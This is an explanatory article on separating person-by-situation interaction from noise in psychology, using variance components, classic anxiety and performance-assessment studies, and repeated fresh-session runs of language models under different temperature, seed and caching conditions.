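# Separating person-by-situation interaction from noise through replicated trials with AI models

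## Persons, situations, their interaction and noise

People differ in how they behave on average, and situations differ in the behaviour they bring out in almost everyone. People also differ in which situations bring out a given behaviour, which psychologists call a person-by-situation interaction. For example, a man may dread speeches and stay composed at funerals while his sister does the reverse, even though the two are anxious equally often over a year. This interaction is hard to measure because behaviour also varies from moment to moment for no lasting reason. The man may have slept badly before the one speech that a psychologist observed. Language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make part of this problem easier. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time without any trace of the earlier attempts, and measure how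 much its answers vary.

### Nine scores, worked by hand

*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) introduces the interaction with a small table of anxiety scores for three people, each in three situations: giving a speech, going on a first date and attending a funeral.

| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Person mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.67 |
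| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.33 |
| Situation mean | 4.33 | 6.00 | 7.33 | 5.89 |

The number in the bottom corner, 5.89, is the grand mean, the average of all nine scores. A person effect is a person's mean minus the grand mean, which is 6.67 − 5.89 = +0.78 for Person 1, −0.22 for Person 2 and −0.56 for Person 3. Similarly, a situation effect is a column's mean minus the grand mean, which is −1.56 for speeches, +0.11 for first dates and +1.44 for funerals.

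Suppose these effects were the whole story. Person 1 runs 0.78 above average and funerals run 1.44 above average, so Person 1 at a funeral ought to score 5.89 + 0.78 + 1.44 = 8.11. The actual score is 9, which leaves 0.89 that neither average explains. The usual formula reaches the same number in one step, as score minus person mean minus situation mean plus grand mean: 9 − 6.67 − 7.33 + 5.89 = 0.89. (The grand mean goes back in at the end because subtracting both means takes the overall level away twice.) Doing this for all nine scores gives the interactions:

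| | Speech | First date | Funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +0.89 | −1.78 | +0.89 |
| Person 2 | +0.89 | +1.22 | −2.11 |
| Person 3 | −1.78 | +0.56 | +1.22 |

Each row and column adds up to zero because the averages have already been subtracted. The result can look quite different from the raw scores. In this table, Person 1 stands out for being calm on first dates. Speeches have the lowest average of the three situations, 4.33 against 7.33 for funerals, so Person 1's 6 for speeches is as far above expectation as the 9 for funerals. Lakey describes Person 1 as highly anxious at funerals and not at speeches or on dates, which is a fair reading of the raw scores of 9, 6 and 5.

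The interactions are also large here. Differences between persons account for 9% of the scores' total squared distance from the grand mean, differences between situations for 41%, and the interactions for the remaining 50%.

In an example from W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest is probably also the most talkative person in the queue. If the gap between any two people also stayed the same size in both places, there would be no interaction, and every entry in the second table would be zero.

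### The basic model

Each combination of a person and a situation, such as Person 1 at a funeral, is a cell. Nothing prevents a researcher from collecting several scores in one cell, and once there are several they will seldom agree exactly. So the full model of a score needs one more term than the hand calculation used:

$$y_{psr} = m + P_p + S_s + I_{ps} + e_{psr}$$

Here $y_{psr}$ is the score of person $p$ in situation $s$ on trial $r$, and $m$ is the overall mean. The person effect, $P_p$, is how far this person scores above or below others across all the situations. The situation effect, $S_s$, is how far this situation raises or lowers people's scores on average. The interaction, $I_{ps}$, is the part of the response that these two effects don't explain and that recurs whenever this person is in this situation. The noise, $e_{psr}$, changes from trial to trial even when the person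 and situation stay the same. The 0.89 in the worked table estimates interaction and noise combined, because each cell holds only one score.

Researchers usually care less about any single effect than about how much each kind of effect varies. A variance component is the part of the total variance that belongs to one source. If the effects are uncorrelated, the components simply add up:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_e$$

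Dividing a variance component by the total gives that source's share. These terms come from generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement that separates the sources of error that older test theory combined into one. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an imaginary writing test in which students write essays on several prompts and several raters mark them. In his invented figures, the variance components add up to 0.64. Students' general writing ability contributes 0.25, or 39%. The interaction of student and prompt contributes another 0.15, or 23%, because different students do better on different topics.

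Brennan calls the prompts and the raters facets. A facet is a set of similar measurement conditions, any of which the tester would have accepted in place of the ones used. Two facets are crossed when every level of one meets every level of the other, as when every rater marks the essays on every prompt. One facet is nested in another when each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other, as when each prompt has its own panel of raters. Nesting is cheaper but loses information, because with separate panels nobody can tell whether a rater is strict about everything or only about that one prompt.

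Unlike in Lakey's table, persons and situations are mostly not crossed in everyday life. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, point out that studies which question people during their ordinary days mix up the situations people get into with the way they interpret them. Someone who reports a tense week may have had more quarrels than other people or may have found the same conversations more threatening. To hold the situations roughly constant, the study had 189 participants take part in six weekly online group discussions with a standard protocol.

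### What the shares meant for the person-situation debate

In 1968 Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* argued that scores on personality questionnaires seldom correlate above about .30 with behaviour measured in other ways. The debate that followed was largely about the sizes of the person and situation shares. A large person share supports broad traits, since an anxious person is then anxious nearly everywhere and a single score for anxiousness predicts a good deal. A large situation share supports situational control, since most people then do what the circumstances call for. Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) called the contest over which side explained more variance heated and futile. Funder's *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009) defends traits but agrees at least that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for declaring a winner. Statistics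 supports them on this, because each share depends on which persons and situations a researcher included. A study of funerals and picnics will find a larger situation share than a study of two funerals, even if the people and their personalities are the same.

A large interaction share instead supports the idea that individuals have stable profiles across situations. Mischel imagines two people with the same average level of aggression, one hostile to subordinates and friendly to superiors, the other the opposite. Averaging would make them look identical. Their patterns count as personality only if they persist, and *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports a test of this at a children's summer camp. Observers recorded each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks, in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or praised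 by an adult. The researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, built one profile from each of two separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two. Pure noise would have produced an average correlation of zero. The averages were .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. So some of the pattern was real, though correlations of this size can't show whether the rest was noise or children changing over the summer. Funder cites a later study in which people's average levels had a stability of about .80 and their profiles only about .30. He notes that a profile is hard to measure reliably because it is a residual, what remains after the averages are subtracted.

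### How a language model produces a response

With AI, the "person" in these designs is usually a language model in a fixed configuration, and the situation is what the prompt, the text given to the model, describes or asks. From the prompt, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. In a long answer, a different draw near the beginning can change everything after it.

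Noise is easy to see when the answer is short. Suppose a prompt describes an approaching speech and asks only for an anxiety rating from 1 to 9, and the model gives the token "5" a probability of 0.3, "6" a probability of 0.5 and "7" a probability of 0.2. Over many runs, each a fresh response to the same prompt, the ratings average 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.7. That spread is run-to-run noise, and it isn't small compared with the interactions in Lakey's table, several of which are 0.89.

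The spread depends partly on a setting called temperature. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the software squares the probabilities, and after rescaling the "6" in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.66. When T is close to zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and make unlikely tokens more probable.

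The draws come from a random number generator, and the sampling seed is the number that starts it. The same seed starts the same sequence of draws. In an example from Cohere's *predictable outputs*, two requests for a random word with the seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia". However, Microsoft's *reproducible output* cautions that identical requests with the same seed can still return somewhat different responses. Without a fixed seed, outputs normally vary, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* tells developers to expect this by default. Measuring noise requires that variation, because two hundred runs on one seed could all repeat a single draw and make the noise look like zero.

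The runs must also be independent, so each one takes place in a fresh session. Ordinary use doesn't alter a model's trained parameters. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier exchange because the software adds the earlier text, or stored notes about it, to the new prompt. A fresh session leaves this material out, so the two-hundredth run starts from the same text as the first.

A human participant cannot repeat a trial exactly. Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations*, observe that nobody enters exactly the same situation twice, if only because time has passed and the person now knows something about it. Psychologists instead use closely similar situations, such as two conference dinners, but a change in behaviour between the dinners may come from differences between the dinners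 themselves. With a language model, a researcher can present the same text again and measure how much of an apparent interaction recurs. If Person 1 were a model, for example, the researcher could resend the funeral prompt and check whether the response was still 0.89 higher than the averages predict.

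## Why one trial per person and situation leaves interaction mixed with error

Lakey's table has only nine scores, but a larger table with one score per person and situation would not show how much of the remainder is interaction either. Suppose a psychologist records one anxiety score for each of a thousand people in each of a hundred situations. She subtracts the person and situation averages, and what remains has a variance of 0.75. Some of this variance is interaction and some is noise, but she cannot work out the proportions from her hundred thousand scores.

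### Why more people and situations don't help

The basic model has four variance components, but a table with one score per cell gives her only three quantities to estimate them from. The covariance between one person's scores in different situations estimates the person variance, because the person effect is all that those scores share. In the same way, the covariance between different people's scores in one situation estimates the situation variance. That leaves the variance of the remainder, which estimates a sum:

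$$\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}} = \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_e$$

Interaction and noise enter each score already added together, and no other score contains the same interaction with different noise. So quite different states of affairs predict the same data:

| | Interaction variance | Noise variance | Sum | Correlation between remainders on two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | .20 |
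| No noise | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| No interaction | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both terms are normally distributed, the three cases produce the same distribution of data, not only the same variance, so no statistic can tell them apart. In statistical terms, the two components are not identified. A second trial in every cell would separate the cases, as the correlations in the last column show. Each correlation is the interaction's share of the remainder (0.15/0.75 = .20 in the top row), because the interaction is the only part of the remainder that the two trials share.

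The proportions of interaction and noise also affect how to interpret a single score. Person 1 was 0.89 more anxious at the funeral than the averages predict. If noise makes up four-fifths of the remainder's variance, the best guess is that one-fifth of that 0.89, or 0.18, would persist across repeated trials. If there is no noise, all of it would persist.

Repeating the study with new people doesn't help either. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, discusses a related case under the name "the problem of one". Every student in an essay test writes on the same single prompt, and several raters mark the essays. A student's general writing ability and that student's knack for this particular prompt then always occur together, which is what it means for two sources of variation to be confounded. Agreement between the raters reflects both. Testing organisations sometimes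 defend their scores with a long series of such studies, each with a different single prompt and all with high correlations between raters. Brennan's reply is that averaging over the series carries the confounding along with it. What would help is even a small extra study in which the same students write on two or more prompts. (Similar trouble returns with AI models when a researcher presents each situation in only one wording.)

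Published interaction shares can therefore be hard to interpret. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, describes a study by Miller, Berg and Archer of how much people disclosed about themselves to different partners. For highly intimate topics, the discloser's general openness accounted for 14% of the variance and the partner's general tendency to elicit disclosure accounted for 1%. Miller, Berg and Archer attributed 86% to the particular relationship between the two people, but Krahé notes that this figure includes error. Without further information, the relationship's true share could be anywhere from 0% to 86%.

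### Endler and Hunt's anxiety questionnaires

In the 1960s the psychologists Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt found a partial workaround. Their S-R Inventory of Anxiousness, published with Rosenstein in 1962, covers eleven situations, from starting a long car journey to crawling along a mountain ledge. For each situation, respondents rate fourteen reactions, or "modes of response", such as a racing heart. Each person gives 154 answers, normally in one sitting.

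The modes of response serve as repeated trials. Suppose that the thought of giving a speech makes someone's heart race, palms sweat and stomach flutter, all more than the averages predict. The excess that the reactions share is counted as person-by-situation interaction. An excess in sweating alone is counted in a residual specific to that person, situation and reaction, which also contains careless answers and other noise. Lakey reports that, across 22 samples, the interaction accounted for 17% of the variance in anxiety, persons for 8% and situations for 7%. Much of the rest presumably comes from the modes of response, because some reactions are more common than others in every situation.

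But a respondent makes all fourteen ratings for a situation within a minute or two, so temporary circumstances can affect them all. Someone who has to give a speech the next morning may rate all fourteen reactions higher for speeches, and someone just back from a pleasant drive may rate all fourteen lower for the car journey. Both effects count as interaction in this design, even though they may be gone a month later. (A bad mood that raises the answers for every situation counts toward the person share instead.) Variation due to the moment of testing is called occasion error. Endler and Hunt could separate the interaction from the peculiarities of single reactions, but not from occasion error.

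Treating reactions as repeated trials also assumes that they all measure the same thing. Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi object in *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness* (1981) that the inventory doesn't clearly distinguish the person from the mode of response. Cartwright pointed out in 1975 that one of the fourteen reactions is enjoying the challenge, which hardly indicates anxiety. A keen climber and a terrified one may both report a racing heart on the ledge.

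Researchers also disputed what such shares could prove. Bowers argued in 1973 for explaining behaviour by interactions, citing eleven studies in which the interaction accounted for more variance than persons or situations did. Golding replied in 1975 that an interaction term supports this view only if researchers show that it isn't an artefact, that it replicates and that its pattern makes sense. A single sitting cannot show replication. Olweus added in 1977 that the proportions depend on the design of the study. *Situation cognition and coherence in personality* (Krahé, 1990) summarises a review by Furnham and Jaspars, which found that studies crossing only persons and situations typically left error inside the interaction and so overestimated it.

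Interaction can also be counted as error. Krahé cites a 1975 survey by Sarason, Smith and Diener of 102 studies, in which interactions explained less variance than persons or situations. However, a typical study of this kind sorts people by a trait score and then compares how the groups respond to different situations. Only a pattern that the high scorers share can count as interaction, so an individual's own pattern of responses across situations, however stable, ends up in the error term.

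*Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness*, a 1975 paper, examines why the inventory had an excellent reliability of .95 although persons accounted for only 5% of the variance. Both figures can be right because they are fractions of different totals. For example, persons might contribute 5% of the variance, differences between situations and reactions that affect everyone equally 55%, and everything peculiar to a person's single answers 40%. The 55% doesn't affect how people rank in anxiousness, so it doesn't enter the reliability calculation. Averaging over 154 answers shrinks the 40% to 40/154, or 0.26%. The reliability of a person's average is then 5/(5 + 0.26), or .95. The paper concludes that researchers should leave variance from situations and response modes out of the total when they judge how much people differ. This is a fair point about the person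 share, but it doesn't show how much of the interaction would last.

### The same science tasks in May and October

School science assessments provide clear evidence that an apparent interaction can be mostly occasion error. Around 1990, several American states were trying out performance assessments, in which pupils carry out a practical task and a trained rater marks the work. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed a number of them in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*. In one task, Paper Towels, pupils tested which of three brands soaked up the most water. In another, Bugs, they designed experiments to find out whether woodlice prefer damp or dry surroundings, and light or dark ones.

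Raters hardly disagreed about such work, though many people had worried that they would. But pupils who did well on one task often did poorly on the next. In analyses that crossed pupils, raters and tasks, the pupil-by-task interaction accounted for 82% of the variance in the science study, 49% in a mathematics study and 48% in California's statewide science assessment. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that a dependable score needs many tasks, and in a journal article the same year they called task sampling the Achilles' heel of these tests. The science study would need about 23 tasks to reach a generalizability coefficient of .80, meaning that a fresh set of tasks and raters would reproduce 80% of the variance in pupils' scores.

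One small data set in the same report is hard to square with that diagnosis. Twenty-six pupils did both Paper Towels and Bugs in May and again in October, and two raters marked the notebooks in which they recorded their work. The estimates were:

| Source of variance | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0.07 | 4% |
| Pupil × task | 0.63 | 32% |
| Pupil × occasion | 0.00 | 0% |
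| Pupil × task × occasion | 1.16 | 59% |
| Pupil × task × occasion × rater, with remaining error | 0.08 | 4% |
| All other sources | 0.03 | 2% |

The pupil-by-task component, 0.63, represents advantages on one task over the other that held in both months. The three-way component, 1.16, represents those that didn't hold, as when a pupil did better at Paper Towels in May and better at Bugs in October. With the May data alone, nobody could have separated the two. On these estimates, they would have appeared as a single pupil-by-task interaction of 1.79, almost two-thirds of which didn't recur. That interaction would have made up 91% of the variance, not far from the 82% in the science analysis without occasions.

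Shavelson and colleagues reported the 59% as the largest source of error in this data set, but their overall conclusion still blamed the choice of tasks. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel objected in 1997 that pupils usually take each task on only one occasion, so a large pupil-by-task component may really reflect the occasion. If the tasks are at fault, test designers can easily sort them into similar groups and draw some from each, but this does not help when a pupil would have done the same task differently on another day.

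The original researchers then reanalyzed their data. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) supports the objection and attributes the variability to both the pupil-by-task and the pupil-by-task-by-occasion components. The earlier work had found that notebooks could replace direct observation of a pupil but computer simulations could not. In the reanalysis, all three methods were equally interchangeable, but only up to a limit set by the pupils' own inconsistency. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, call the two-occasion study perhaps the only one of its kind for science performance assessments, and say researchers seldom vary the occasion because of the expense.

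With 26 pupils, two tasks and two occasions, the exact figures are uncertain. The pupils also averaged about 4.5 points out of 6, which left little room for differences in overall ability. And five months is a long time in a child's education. Some pupils may have learned or forgotten something relevant to one task, so the 1.16 probably contains real change as well as the accidents of a particular day. The second rater can't help to separate these, because both raters marked the same performance. Still, the study makes clear that the remainder in a one-trial design has at least three parts:

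$$\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}} = \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_{PSO} + \sigma^2_e$$

Here $\sigma^2_{PSO}$ is the variance of person-by-situation effects that last for only one occasion, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between trials within an occasion. Two trials on the same afternoon would separate $\sigma^2_e$ from the other two terms. A researcher needs several occasions, with several trials on each, to separate all three.

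*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes a similar division for professional judgement. It uses the term pattern noise for the difference between a judge's sentence and the one expected from that judge's usual severity and the usual sentence for the case. Pattern noise has a stable part, such as a lasting harshness towards fraud, and an occasional part, called occasion noise, such as the effect of a bad morning. Despite its name, stable pattern noise is an interaction, since it would recur. In one of the book's main examples, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders. Pattern noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, about as large as the differences between the judges in average severity. But each judge sentenced each offender only once, so we cannot tell from these data how much of the 2.4 years was stable.

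### What researchers can do with human participants

The obvious remedy is to test people again. When people fill in the same personality questionnaire twice under similar conditions, they tend to change some of their answers, as Goldberg describes in *The Reliability of Reliability*. These changes give an estimate of noise, but memory can make it too small. For the psychologist whose true figures are 0.15 for interaction and 0.60 for noise, if participants remember and repeat their earlier answers in half of the cells, the noise in those cells recurs too, and she will estimate the interaction at 0.45, three times its real size.

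A longer wait between tests weakens people's memory of the first one but gives their lives more time to change. A participant who joins a debating club between the tests may no longer dread speeches, and the analysis will count that improvement as noise. Practice is a problem at any interval. The researcher can subtract the average change if everyone becomes equally calm on the second test, but if some people get used to speeches faster than others, the difference looks like unreliability. No interval avoids all of these problems, so it makes sense to try more than one.

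Researchers can instead collect several indicators in each cell, as Endler and Hunt did with their fourteen reactions. Adding items or observers takes little effort and reduces the error specific to each one. It does not reduce occasion error, which affects all of them together. A long questionnaire filled in once can therefore give a precise estimate of interaction and occasion error combined, rather than of interaction alone.

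Another approach is to compare a person's profile across two periods or sets of encounters, as Shoda, Mischel and Wright did in 1994 with the summer-camp observations. Averaging over many encounters removes much of the moment-to-moment noise, but the stable part of a child's profile may not come from the child's personality. "Teased by another child" covers many different events, and one child may have had the same tormentor all summer while another met only mild jokes. This difference in circumstances would recur in both sets of encounters and look like a difference in how the children respond to teasing.

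Latent state-trait models, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, use several indicators measured on several occasions. A person's state is what the indicators share on one occasion, and the trait is what the states share across occasions. The model divides the variance of each indicator into a trait part, a part specific to the occasion and measurement error. This improves on a single sitting, but in the usual application the researcher doesn't know what situation each person was in on each occasion. The occasion-specific part therefore combines the effect of the situation, its interaction with the person and any passing mood. Separating these requires observing the same people repeatedly in the same known situations, with more than one trial per cell.

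There is one well-known test for interaction that needs only a single score per cell. John Tukey proposed it in 1949, and it works by assuming that the interaction has a particular shape:

$$I_{ps} = \lambda P_p S_s$$

In this model, the interaction is λ times the person effect times the situation effect. If λ is positive, people who are more anxious on average react more strongly to the differences between situations, so the gaps between people widen in the more frightening ones. Because λ alone describes this pattern, the rest of the remainder can serve as an estimate of noise. In Lakey's table, the best-fitting λ is −0.42, and the pattern accounts for only about 5% of the squared remainders. The other 95% could be noise or an interaction of some other shape, and Tukey's test can't distinguish them. The profiles that interest personality psychologists are mostly of other shapes. For example,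 one person's fear of speeches and another's fear of funerals may be unrelated to how anxious either is on average.

Double-pass experiments, a method from research on perception, are an exception to the rule that nobody can face exactly the same trial twice. Participants complete a long series of trials and later repeat the same series. David Green used this method to study hearing in the 1960s. A listener tries to detect a faint tone in hundreds of bursts of random hiss, then hears the identical sounds again. Hardly anyone could recognise one burst among hundreds, so memory contributes very little. If the listener's answers depended only on the sound, they would be the same on both passes, so the rate of disagreement between passes shows how much variation arises within the listener. With several listeners, the method can also reveal a genuine interaction between person and stimulus, since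 two listeners may disagree with each other about the same burst on both passes.

Tiredness and practice can still differ between the passes, but this is about as close to an exact repetition as human research gets. Such repetition depends on stimuli that are brief, numerous and easy to forget. A participant who has just described how anxious a parent's funeral made them will remember the question, and probably the answer, when asked again.

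## What a rerun of a language model repeats exactly and what it does not

When a researcher resends the funeral prompt in a fresh session, the prompt's text is exactly the same, but the model's answer is a new random draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting variation in answers prediction noise.

But a trial also depends on the server that runs the model, the software that samples the tokens and whatever scores the text. A rerun repeats some of these exactly, while others vary from run to run or change over weeks.

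### The parts of a trial

| Part of the trial | What happens to it in a rerun | Where its effects go in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | Fixed, as long as the same model answers | Person and interaction |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) | Fixed | Person and interaction, if the researcher counts it as part of the model's configuration |
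| User prompt | Fixed, down to the exact wording | Situation and interaction |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | Fixed, unless the provider changes a default | Person and interaction; they also set the amount of noise |
| Random draws | New each time, unless the researcher reuses a seed | Run-to-run noise |
| Hardware and batching | Vary with the load on the server | Run-to-run noise |
| Provider's version of the model and its software | The same for weeks or months, then changes | Occasion error, or false interaction if different cells run at different times |
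| Tools and simulated users | New responses each time; live sources such as web pages also drift | Run-to-run noise, and occasion error from the drift |
| Scorer | Fixed if it is a simple program; varies if a person or an AI model does the scoring | Run-to-run noise; consistent errors go into person, situation or interaction |

Treating the decoding settings as part of the "person", here the model, is mainly a convention. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 100 times on each of ten prompts and left the settings at each provider's defaults. They reasoned that the same temperature has different effects in different models, and that users get the defaults. This is sensible, but their "model" component then describes the model together with its provider's settings, so some of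 the difference between two models could come from the temperatures their providers chose.

The weights stay the same only if the same model answers every request. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes an optional setting that resends refused requests to another model. With this setting on, Claude Opus 4.8 might answer a prompt about computer security while Claude Opus 5 answers every other prompt. The substitution would recur on each rerun and affect only certain situations, so it would look like an interaction. A researcher should leave the setting off and count a refusal as a response.

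In longer trials, a second language model sometimes plays a user who argues or asks for help. Its replies also vary between runs, and the run-to-run noise includes that variation. Writing the user's lines in advance removes this source of noise, but fixed lines may stop making sense when the tested model replies differently.

Scoring can also add errors. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on function calling, in which a model has to name the right function and fill in its arguments. Malformed output accounted for 30% of one model's failures, 7% of another's and less than 1% of the third's. If a model produces malformed output mainly in one kind of situation, the analysis will count a formatting problem as interaction. Haase and colleagues lost 130 of their 12,000 responses because the automatic scoring service timed out, which could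 bias a cell's average if long responses time out more often. When an AI model does the scoring, its scores for the same response can also vary. Scoring one stored response several times can isolate this variation, but ordinary reruns can't, because each one produces a new response as well as a new score.

### When runs are independent

Two runs in a cell are independent if, once you know the cell's true average, the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of the other. Starting each run in a fresh session normally ensures this, and it also rules out practice effects and tiredness.

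Some systems, such as chatbots with stored memory, carry information from one run to the next. An agent (a model that acts through tools) may also leave files in its workspace, so the next run can start with the work half done. Researchers can avoid these problems by switching memory off and restoring the workspace to its original state before each run.

Caching means storing results to avoid repeating work, and it takes two forms. Some client software stores the finished response and returns it whenever the same request comes again, so 200 runs produce one response and 199 copies of it. Providers use prompt caching, which saves computing time by storing only intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. The model still draws a new response each time, and no earlier answer carries over through the cache.

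However, prompt caching can slightly change the calculation. When the beginning of a prompt is cached, the model processes fewer tokens at once, and the hardware may group its additions differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports different answers with and without the cache, even when the server handled each request alone. The first run in a cell may therefore differ slightly from later runs, which use the cached prompt. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting that turns prompt caching off. Claude Opus 5 doesn't cache prompts shorter than 512 tokens, so caching wouldn't affect a one-paragraph prompt about a funeral.

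### Seeds: replicates and copies

Two runs with different sampling seeds use unrelated random numbers, so their responses are separate draws from the model's distribution. These responses are replicates, and their spread estimates the run-to-run noise.

Suppose instead that a researcher uses seed 7 for every run, on a system that repeats its calculations exactly. On the earlier prompt, the model answers 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If that seed happens to produce a 7, all two hundred runs return 7. The average is then 7.0 instead of 5.9 and the estimated noise is zero, so the researcher would mistake a 1.1-point difference due to chance for a lasting feature of the cell.

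The effect on the whole study is easy to calculate. Once the person and situation averages are out, the variance of the cell means is approximately

$$\sigma^2_I + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n} \;\text{ with } n \text{ replicates,} \qquad \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_e \;\text{ with } n \text{ copies.}$$

In the psychologist's study, the interaction variance is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.60. Averaging ten independent replicates in each cell reduces the noise variance to 0.06, for a total of 0.21, and the researcher can estimate the noise from the spread within cells. Ten identical copies of one response leave the total at 0.75 with no spread within cells, so she reports an interaction variance five times its real size. Running the same code again gives the same result and doesn't reveal the error.

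Wang observes that fixing the seed, unlike lowering the temperature, leaves the mean unchanged. This is true on average over all the seeds a researcher could have picked, but the one she uses still adds chance error to every cell.

Seed 7 produces the same random numbers in every cell, but the model applies them to different probabilities for each prompt. After a few tokens the responses are different texts, and the fortieth random number may select a verb in one and a comma in another. An unusually anxious seed-7 response about speeches is therefore no reason to expect an unusually anxious seed-7 response about funerals. Unlike a testing day shared by all the participants in a study, a seed is not a condition that the cells share, so runs are nested in cells and the analysis should normally have no term for the seed.

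One-token answers can be an exception. Suppose the model answers 5, 6 or 7 for speeches with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and 6, 7 or 8 for funerals with the same probabilities. The software might draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pick the lowest rating if the number is below 0.3, the middle one if it is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the highest otherwise. If both prompts use the same random number, the funeral rating is always one point higher, so a single pair of runs gives the true difference. If they use separate random numbers, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.

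Coupled-sampling methods deliberately link runs across cells to compare prompts with fewer runs. This crosses runs with cells, so the analysis needs a term for the run. A researcher who isn't using these methods should use new seeds in every cell or set no seeds.

### What temperature zero measures

Many researchers set the temperature to zero to remove noise. The software then always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, each cell then has only one possible output, so a second run adds no information. But the researcher is no longer measuring the model's average behaviour, so the results can show an interaction that is absent from the averages or hide one that is present.

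For example, suppose two models answer the funeral prompt with either a 5 or an 8. Model A gives the 5 a probability of 0.51 and Model B gives it 0.49. Their average ratings are nearly equal, at 6.47 and 6.53. At temperature zero, however, Model A always answers 5 and Model B always answers 8. If the two models give the same ratings in every other situation, this three-point gap will look like a strong and perfectly repeatable interaction. Conversely, a model that agrees to a request 55% of the time and one that agrees 95% of the time look identical at temperature zero, because both always agree.

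Greedy outputs are still the right thing to measure if the deployed system will run at temperature zero. For most questions about how a model tends to behave, keeping the ordinary temperature and averaging over runs is better.

As of late 2026, researchers can no longer choose the temperature for many leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only value that model accepts. Google has ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error in future generations. Ignoring the setting is worse for research than rejecting it, because code that sets the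 temperature to zero runs normally and the researcher may report a setting that never took effect.

OpenAI has also deprecated its seed setting, and its newer Responses interface has none, according to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes a seed, but Google promises only a best effort to repeat the response.

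A service without a seed setting can still be used to measure interaction, because estimating noise requires fresh draws, which such a service provides automatically. However, researchers cannot regenerate a particular response later, so they should save every one. Those who need full control can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machines.

### Why identical requests can still differ

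Hosted models sometimes give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Part of the reason is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100 but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because in the first case it would round 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

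The order of addition can change between two identical requests because a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the programs on its graphics chips divide up the sums according to the batch's size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab. The same batch gives the same result every time, but which requests share a batch depends on who else is using the service. *Vosti* (2026) lists other time-saving techniques that can change the arithmetic, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that some programs also add the results of parallel calculations to a total in whatever order they finish.

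In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured the effect in a November 2026 audit of decision models, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. They ran ten model configurations on a benchmark about social stereotypes, almost all at temperature zero, and then reran them with new shuffle seeds. Unlike a sampling seed, a shuffle seed only sets the order of the questions, which determines which questions share a batch. The new seeds changed 0.52% of 1.19 million matched decisions. In one case, when asked which parents were attentive, a small Qwen model chose the low-income parents under one seed and the affluent parents under two others.

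The changes were concentrated in a few models. The same small Qwen model changed up to 4.2% of its choices in a category. Configurations outside the most affected group changed at most 1.6% of their choices or gave bit-identical results. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also reran the ten configurations with the batch size fixed at 16, and again 0.52% of decisions changed.

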